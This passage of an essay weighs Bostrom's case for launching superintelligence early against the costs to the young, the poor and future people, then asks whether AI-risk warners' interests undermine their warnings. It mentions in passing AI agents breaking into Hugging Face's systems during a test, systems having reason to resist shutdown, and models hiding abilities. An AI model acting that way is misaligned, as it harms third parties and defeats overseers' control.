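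Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It rules out much of what advocates of a pause want now, but it includes a pause when a developer would most like to release its product. Safety tests can also justify a longer wait. When Bostrom adds them to the same scenario and treats the starting risk as unknown, the average pause grows from 1.3 years to 3.2, and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%.

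Bostrom's models overstate the harm of waiting. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That is more than three times the real rate: about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Most people have a tiny chance of dying soon and a large one decades from now, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than his models imply.

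The correction makes a large difference in some cases. Suppose the yearly chance of dying is 1%, which allows for today's population growing older during the wait. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait under Bostrom's formula then increases from 8 months to about eight and a half years. With a starting risk of 5%, launching at once is still the best choice under the formula.

### Why the old and the young differ

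An average also hides how differently a delay affects people, as a simplified calculation shows. The calculation leaves out discounting, quality of life and the value of the year spent waiting, and assumes that success would give everyone the same very long life.

Let m be a person's chance of dying in the coming year, and suppose a year's delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from p to p − d. If the launch happens now, she has a 1 − p chance of the long life. If it happens in a year, she must first survive the year and then the launch, so her chance is (1 − m)(1 − p + d). Waiting is better for her if:

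d > m(1 − p)/(1 − m)

The table applies this to a risk of 20%. The ages are approximate and refer to rich countries.

| Yearly chance of dying | Typical person | Cut in risk that makes a year's wait worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25-year-old | 0.08 percentage points |
| 1% | 60-year-old | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 85-year-old | 8.9 points |
| 20% | Someone gravely ill | 20 points, which is the whole risk |

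All four people face the same risk of catastrophe and benefit equally from safety research, but they differ in how likely they are to die while waiting. To make the wait worthwhile, the 85-year-old needs a cut in the risk of catastrophe over 100 times as large as the 25-year-old does. No improvement in safety could make it worthwhile for someone whose chance of dying within the year is higher than the chance that the launch kills everyone.

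Suppose a year of research would cut the risk from 20% to 18%. Waiting would then be better for anyone whose chance of dying that year was below about 2.4%, which in a rich country includes most people under 70. So on these assumptions, restraint would improve most people's chances of survival but worsen those of the old and the sick. Young adults' growing wariness of AI fits this calculation, though probably few of them have made it.

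### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that helping a person matters more the worse off she is. Bostrom argues that it favors launching AI earlier, because people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and the sick are also the least able to wait for better odds.

Old people are less obviously worse off, since an 85-year-old has already had more life than most people get. One could hold that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that later years add little, which would give the young the stronger claim and make the best date considerably later. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

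That is a good reason not to disregard the old. But the argument works less well for the poor. Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger. The harm from a short delay, however, depends on how many people die during it. About 7 in every 1,000 Indians die each year, compared with about 13 in every 1,000 Japanese, because Japan's population is much older. A year's delay would therefore reduce the average Japanese person's chance of living to see the cure more than the average Indian's.

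Poverty can still be a reason to hurry if the improvements from AI reach poor people, because people with harder lives would gain more from them. In Bostrom's table, for example, doubling the quality of life after success cuts the wait at a 20% risk from 2.6 years to zero.

### Whether the cures would reach everyone

In Bostrom's models, everyone alive gets the long life. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got it. Average remaining life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, from a starting point of 40 years.

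A less extreme outcome also changes the answer. If 1% of people get 1,400 years and everyone else keeps 40, the average is 53.6 years, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 25%. Even that 25% relies on an average in which the gains of a few offset the losses of everyone else. A farmer who knows she is in the other 99% would lose expected years from any risk.

Combinations of drugs made HIV survivable in rich countries from 1996, but ten years later most Africans who needed the drugs still weren't getting them. Generic versions eventually cut the price from more than $10,000 a year to around $100, and treatment spread widely. A cure for aging might spread the same way, and many poor people would die before it reached them. If the aim is to help them, shortening that delay may do as much good as building superintelligence sooner.

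Medicine can also improve without superintelligence. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that only predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Governments could restrict the most capable general models and leave such tools alone. Most proposals for restraint would also leave today's chatbots in use, so a nurse could still use one for her forms during a pause. But she would lose whatever extra help a better model could have given her.

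Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow aging by 90%, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to live that long. But he never estimates how likely such progress is. A reader fairly complained that this omission biases the main results toward haste. Anyone who expects a breakthrough in aging research within 20 years should be willing to wait longer than the tables suggest.

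### Children, future people and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences, was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects to leaving out future people, whom Bostrom had put at the center of his earlier work. He also thinks most people care about more than their own well-being. He expects most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a thousand-year life, even if the chance were only 1%.

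Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. That may be true of living relatives, but it doesn't cover grandchildren who haven't been born, who can't want anything for her sake and would never exist if the launch failed.

Even a little concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. A reader of the forum version considered the case with a 20% risk and a best wait of 8 months, and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations. The best wait grew to 11 years, which cut life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the chance of extinction from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half, the best wait would be at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's first table of waiting times.

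The same reader noticed that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone like the certain death of 97% of people, provided the survivors get 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the certain deaths, even though the survivors could have children and the gamble would probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that people may object to the certain deaths for further reasons, such as the unequal outcomes and the deliberate killing. That explains why this option seems horrible, but it is no reason to ignore the harm extinction would add to the deaths.

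Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a company that launched superintelligence would in effect be operating on everyone at once. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree.

A defender of haste could correctly answer that nobody has asked dying patients whether they consent to a delay. But in medicine, regulators may withhold an unproven drug without polling the people who want it, while a doctor may not give it to people who refuse. This practice can do real harm, because patients who are denied the drug may die. Consent is less useful than Häggström suggests for deciding how long a delay should last, but the lack of it is a strong objection to letting a few executives choose the date.

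### Growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), where the possible gain is higher income. In his basic model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can switch AI off at any time and keep what it has gained. The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The results below assume that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

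| What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | Best time to run AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the doubling before it | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

A small change in people's preferences shifts the choice from a one-in-three gamble with everyone's life to a brief experiment. People who are already comfortable gain little from more goods, so they have more reason to protect their lives.

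Jones calculates how long society as a whole should run AI, but the same calculation can be done for rich and poor separately. In the middle row, someone with half the average income would want to run AI for about eleven and a half years, while someone with twice the average would never switch it on. This is the best support in economics for the claim that caution suits people who are already well off. But the calculation assumes that AI raises every income at the same rate. If most of the growth went to the owners of AI companies, a poor worker would bear the same risk of extinction for a much smaller raise.

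Bostrom notes that the risk worth taking is much greater when Jones assumes that AI also reduces deaths. Both the gain and the loss are then measured in years of life, and extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra goods do.

### Pauses that might never end

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, defends acceleration on similar grounds. He gives far more weight to people alive today than to guesses about the distant future, and he expects advanced AI to bring rapid growth and better medicine. About 620 million people die every ten years at the present rate, so if AI could save most of them, a ten-year delay would be one of the deadliest policies in history.

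Barnett also fears that a pause would become permanent. In a 2023 debate he divided past moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and resumed them under safety rules within a few years. The nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in 1958 and later resumed, but a 1963 treaty permanently banned tests in the atmosphere. Barnett thought an indefinite pause on AI would be much worse than a brief one, and that enforcing it might require a dangerously powerful global authority.

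If only people now alive count, even a small chance that a delay becomes permanent matters. The year's delay described earlier cuts the risk from 20% to 18%, while 0.75% of people die in the meantime. It raises the average person's chance of reaching the long life from 80% to about 81.4%. If the delay had more than about a 2% chance of becoming permanent, it would do that person more harm than good.

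The danger looks different to someone who also counts future people, because a later generation could lift a ban but nobody could undo an extinction. The incentives also differ from those in Barnett's examples. Few companies stood to gain from bomb tests in the atmosphere, but investors with trillions of dollars in AI would press every year for a pause to end.

Bostrom shares the fear and adds others. Development might move to less cooperative countries or to the military. Computing power might pile up during a pause, so that AI would advance dangerously fast afterwards. He also describes how a pause could drag on unintentionally. If the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, each group will have a reason to wait a little longer, while the people with a reason to hurry keep dying.

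He therefore prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up part of its lead to work on safety. The pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. The leading developer's shareholders bear most of the cost, and patients waiting for a cure may lose little, since the rival is still working. A worldwide ban delays everybody, so patients lose much more. Disclosure rules barely delay anyone, and their main cost is compliance, which can weigh heavily on small firms.

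### Who pays for haste

Moving fast also does harm, much of it to people with no stake in an AI company. Workers who lose their jobs are the clearest case. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their employers cut staff in the 1970s and 1980s. Death rates among the men were 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs, and were still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. For someone who lost his job at 40, that meant a life at least a year shorter.

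The speed of the change affects how many people lose their jobs. If workers stay in an occupation for 40 years, about 2.5% of them retire each year. If AI halves the occupation over 20 years, employers can stop hiring and nobody has to lose a job. If AI halves it in five years, only an eighth of the workers retire in that time, and more than a third have to lose their jobs. Slower progress would spare many of these people, though a pause on training new models wouldn't stop employers from replacing staff with the models they already have.

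Data centers also harm people who live near them. When Elon Musk's xAI built one in Memphis in 2024, it ran gas turbines for electricity close to Boxtown, a mostly black neighborhood that already had heavy industry and poor air. Residents said nobody had consulted them. The city gained tax revenue and some jobs, but those jobs don't necessarily go to the people who breathe the exhaust.

Households far from any data center can also pay for data centers through their electricity bills. PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of these payments for one year to existing and expected data centers. A higher electricity bill takes a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's. Building data centers more slowly would give power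 companies time to add supply, but regulators could also make data centers pay more of the cost without slowing AI.

Accidents can also hurt people who never chose to use the technology. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was in control. Hugging Face was also a bystander when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test.

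Delaying self-driving cars could also lead to deaths. Around 40,000 people a year have died on American roads recently, most of them in crashes that involved human error. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated that allowing self-driving cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands more lives over several decades than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But their argument applies to cars that are already safer than human drivers, which the Uber test car that killed Herzberg was not.

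If building AI too fast led to human extinction, the young would lose the most. A five-year-old in a rich country can expect to live at least another 75 years even if medicine never improves, while an 85-year-old can expect about six. The median age is about 18 in Nigeria and 49 in Japan. The youngest populations are mostly in poor countries, whose people have had little say in how fast American and Chinese companies build AI.

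## Whether a speaker's interests bear on the truth of the warning

Logicians call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Some critics reason this way when they conclude that the danger from AI isn't real because many people who warn about it are well off, profit from the alarm or would lose little from a delay. The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the critics are right about those people.

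Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler gave his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When other countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry reminded people of this history. The philosopher Maarten Boudry tells the story in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) and says the history is irrelevant because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

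The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the genetic fallacy in 1934. A few years later Hans Reichenbach, who had lost his university post in Berlin and fled to Istanbul, insisted that where a theory came from and whether it is well supported are separate questions. He was apparently answering the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own, according to *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019).

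### Checking an argument and taking someone's word

Boudry thinks a claim's origins are irrelevant only when we have other good evidence. Anyone who can follow the proof that there is no largest prime number can ignore whether the person who taught it was drunk. But if a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you will stop taking the claim seriously because you had only his word for it, even though the CIA could still be listening. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *The Genetic Fallacy*. We can't work through all the possibilities in a chess game ourselves, so we trust a chess computer's move based on our knowledge of how the program chooses moves.

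Warnings about AI are partly arguments and partly testimony. Anyone can examine the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and whether that argument is sound doesn't depend on the shareholdings of the person making it. But when a company says that an unreleased model misbehaved in a private test, outsiders have to take the company's word, so they can reasonably ask what the company gains by saying so.

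A speaker's motives can matter a little even when readers can examine the argument. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines finishing an intricate mathematical proof while under pressure to publish. The pressure doesn't make the proof wrong, but it is a reason to trust it less until someone has rechecked it. Similarly, a reader may follow every step of a drug company's study without knowing about the trials the company didn't publish. The company's motive gives her a reason to look for those trials, but she can't infer their results from it.

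### How much a warning should change a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. The size of the change depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner apply this approach to the reliability of the person making an argument.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. Then you hear a warning from someone who would give it 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger is real in 100, and she warns in 80 of those. It isn't real in the other 900, but she still warns in 180 of them. That makes 260 warnings, of which 80 are correct, so your estimate should rise to 80/260, or about 31%.

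Now suppose you discover that she sells safety tests and would warn 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real. She would give 90 correct warnings and 810 false ones, so each warning would have a 90/900 chance of being correct, which is 10% again. The table compares these two speakers with two others.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Your belief after a warning | Your belief if she says nothing |
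|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Warns regardless | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Tempted to exaggerate | 90% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| Usually wrong | 20% | 80% | 3% | 31% |

Discovering the motive takes your belief from 31% back to 10%, where it was before the warning, but no lower. To go lower, you would need to think that she warns more often when there is no danger than when there is. Klement points out that such speakers are rare. Even a magic eight-ball, which answers at random, gets half of its yes-or-no questions right. To be wrong most of the time, a person needs some unusual habit, like a teenager's determination to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe.

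Most people with an interest in raising the alarm are probably closer to the speaker who is tempted to exaggerate, so their warnings deserve less weight, but still some. Two people can agree about a speaker's reliability and still disagree about the danger because they started with different estimates of how likely it was. Someone who first put the probability at one in a thousand would raise it only to about four in a thousand after hearing the fairly reliable speaker.

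Motives can count indirectly against a claim when nobody without a motive supports it. Suppose that at least one unpaid expert would speak up 95% of the time if a danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. If only paid experts give the warning, the silence of the others should lower the probability of danger from 10% to about 1%. This would be a serious objection if only company executives worried about AI risk, but many academics with no stake in the companies have also warned about it.

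### Warnings that cost the speaker something

*A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* divides a speaker's credibility into trustworthiness, meaning the intention to give accurate information, and expertise, meaning the ability to do so. A person who gives up money to issue a warning shows that she probably means it, but not that she is right. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control that costs her campaign donations. We may admire her courage, but it would be a fallacy to conclude that her position is correct.

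Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares to stay free to criticize the company, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, according to Alexander. That figure is only as reliable as his judgment, and people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

Suppose a well-informed employee would resign in protest 40% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. Her resignation should raise an observer's belief that the danger is real from 10% to about 47%. If she would resign 40% of the time either way, her resignation should leave that belief at 10%, even if she were just as sincere.

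How much the resignations show also depends on how many people could have resigned. Alexander says that dozens of people have left AI companies to warn about the dangers or campaign against them. If the companies employed 5,000 researchers, and one in a thousand would leave in alarm even if AI were safe, we would expect five such departures from false alarm alone. Dozens would be harder to explain as false alarms, though nobody knows the true rate. The public also hears much less about researchers who looked at the same systems, felt reassured and kept working.

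Reassurance can go against a speaker's interests too. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* treats the direction and strength of a source's bias separately from its expertise. So if an investor and a safety researcher are equally expert, a warning that AI is dangerous is better evidence when it comes from the investor, and a claim that the danger is small is better evidence when it comes from the researcher.

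### Many people with one source

If three fairly reliable speakers reached their conclusions separately, their warnings together would raise a reader's confidence that the danger is real from 10% to about 88%. Confidence would rise only to 31% if they were all repeating one report, however many others repeated it.

People can agree because of a shared cause, without copying one another. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argues that if evolution would have given us an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that nearly everyone holds it is no reason to think it justified. Parfit adds that it may still be justified for other reasons.

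Fifty safety researchers who read the same books and forums don't count as fifty independent warnings. They still count as more than one, because each could have found a flaw in the arguments and left the field. People outside the community, such as Steve Bannon, are more independent but often know less about machine learning. The most useful opinions may be those of the AI researchers in Grace's survey who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines, since they understand the technology and are less likely to have absorbed the safety community's views. However, their estimates may be little more than guesses.

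Reassurance needs the same discount. If ten investors are calm because they all trust the same fund manager, they supply one opinion between them.

### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unsupported because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. Kahane sets out the steps:

1. Some cause explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That cause doesn't tend to lead people to the truth.
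3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

If someone flipped a coin to decide whether to believe that AI was dangerous, her belief would be unjustified even if it were true, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever AI was like. *The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan, 2015) explains that philosophers call a belief insensitive to the truth when the person would still hold it if it were false.

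To debunk a belief by pointing to an irrelevant cause, critics have to show that the cause fully explains the belief and that evidence played no part, which is hard to do. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane notes that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this doesn't undermine relativity. Kahane also mentions a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease gave Marx the ideas, he might later have found good reasons for them.

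Jacob Coxon's scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, if Townhall described it correctly, might explain how he became interested in AI risk. To debunk his belief that AI is dangerous, Townhall would have to show that he would hold it regardless of what he saw in three years of building large models. Even that would show only that he had no good reason for the belief. As Kahane says, a successful debunking argument doesn't make a belief false or justify the opposite belief.

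Kahane also notes that both sides of a dispute may be open to debunking. If we discount a founder's alarm because he owns part of Anthropic, we should also discount an investor's calm because he owns part of a chip maker, since he would probably have been calm even if AI were about to go badly wrong. If fear of change can explain the worry, as Hanson suggests, love of novelty can explain the enthusiasm. Someone who thought the danger 10% likely before hearing either the founder or the investor would still think it 10% likely after discounting both. A critic who debunks the warnings and then concludes that AI is safe mistakes the loss of evidence of danger for evidence of safety.

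Srinivasan doubts that debunking arguments can show that people lack knowledge. One of her objections is that a strict sensitivity test rules out far too much knowledge. If you were a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a computer, you would still believe that you weren't one, so that belief is insensitive. If an insensitive belief can't be knowledge, you arguably don't know that you have hands either. Debunkers also have to apply their test to themselves, because their own views about what counts as knowledge depend on where they studied.

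Her most relevant objection for the AI debate concerns how to describe the cause of a belief. She imagines a critic who says that she is a feminist only because left-wing teachers indoctrinated her. She would answer that her feminism comes from reflecting on women's experiences, and that her critic's views come from a false ideology. Similarly, a critic might say that a worried AI researcher believes whatever her student group taught her, and the researcher might answer that she read the arguments and found them convincing. To decide which description is right, we need to know whether the arguments are good, which is what the two disagree about.

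This problem seems less serious for AI than for ethics or religion, because people can observe what AI systems do. If a researcher lowers her estimate of the danger when a new model behaves better than she expected, her student group can't fully explain her belief.

Kahane thinks debunking has the most force where people have run out of reasons and rely on intuition. He is writing about ethics, but the point also applies to numerical estimates of extinction risk. A researcher who can give reasons for thinking that AI might escape human control still can't derive a figure of 10% rather than 3% from them, so her temperament, friends and employer are more likely to influence the number.

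### What people notice from where they stand

Social position can also affect which dangers people think to look for. Standpoint theory holds that what people can know depends partly on their place in society, and that people with less power may better understand the arrangements that hold them back. The Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács argued in 1922 that workers could see how capitalism really worked because they kept running into its constraints, whereas owners took it for granted. Feminist scholars later made similar arguments about women.

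Wylie and Sismondo (2015), in *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, describe several cases in which researchers missed something because of who they were. Economists left women's unpaid work at home out of their estimates of national output. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg based a theory of moral development on interviews with boys, and Carol Gilligan later objected to this. The men who did this work could leave women out without being dishonest.

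Standpoint theory claims less than its critics often assume. Wylie and Sismondo say it is hard to find anyone who thinks that oppressed people are automatically right, and oppression can deprive people of the education and information they need to understand their situation. A standpoint theorist also has to say which subjects a group understands better, and why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the uncontroversial example of car mechanics, who know more than drivers about what is wrong with a car because they repair cars for a living.

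Residents of Boxtown are well placed to notice when a data center's turbines make the air worse, and a defendant wrongly flagged by court software may ask questions that its designers never considered. Neither has any special insight into whether a future model would resist being switched off. *Standpoint Then and Now* suggests that a standpoint's advantage is probably limited to knowledge of the social world. Kate Crawford's remark about affluent white men is therefore a good reason to suspect that they overlooked biased software, but it gives little support to the idea that superintelligence is harmless.

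However, some AI risks depend on social facts as well as technical ones. Gradual disempowerment is partly a prediction about how governments will treat people whose labor they no longer need. Someone who has lived under a dictatorship funded by oil may be able to judge that prediction better than a programmer in San Francisco.

Srinivasan describes a tradition of scholars, including Nietzsche and Michel Foucault, who ask what a belief does in society instead of whether it is true. The historian Samuel Moyn, for example, argues that talk of human rights has helped powerful countries justify intervening in weaker ones. He can believe this and still think that torture violates human rights. Similarly, a warning about extinction could be true and still help a few large companies. Evidence that it helps them is a reason to be careful about how legislators write the rules, but it doesn't cast doubt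 on the danger.

### Deciding whom to believe

Few voters can evaluate a paper on AI control, and few legislators have time to. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed questions for judging an expert's word, some of which appear in *Trust based on bias*. They include what exactly the expert said, whether she is personally reliable, whether other experts agree and whether her claim is based on evidence.

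Suppose a researcher tells a Senate committee that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. A senator should notice that she hasn't said a pause would lower that chance. He could ask what observation would make her change the number, and whether the colleagues who agree with her reached their views independently. He should also ask about her salary and shares, because they bear on her reliability. He should ask the same questions of a witness who says there is nothing to worry about.

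Legislators can rely less on trust by requiring a company to publish its test results or let outsiders repeat the tests. The company's motives then matter less, because other people can check its claims, whether reassuring or alarming. Penalties for false statements make testimony more informative, because they discourage a company from saying the same thing whatever the facts are.

Protecting employees who speak out makes their warnings weaker evidence that they are sincere, because they have less to lose by resigning or complaining. But many people who know something important can't afford to lose their jobs, and without protection a committee will hear mainly from those who are rich enough or alarmed enough to speak anyway. It is probably better to hear from more of them and check what they say.

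A committee's choice of whom to invite can determine which problems it hears about. Most of the outsiders who informed New Jersey's AI committee, for example, came from industry. A committee that wants to know whether a model hides its abilities should call people who have tested it. To learn what hiring software does to applicants, it should also call some applicants the software rejected.
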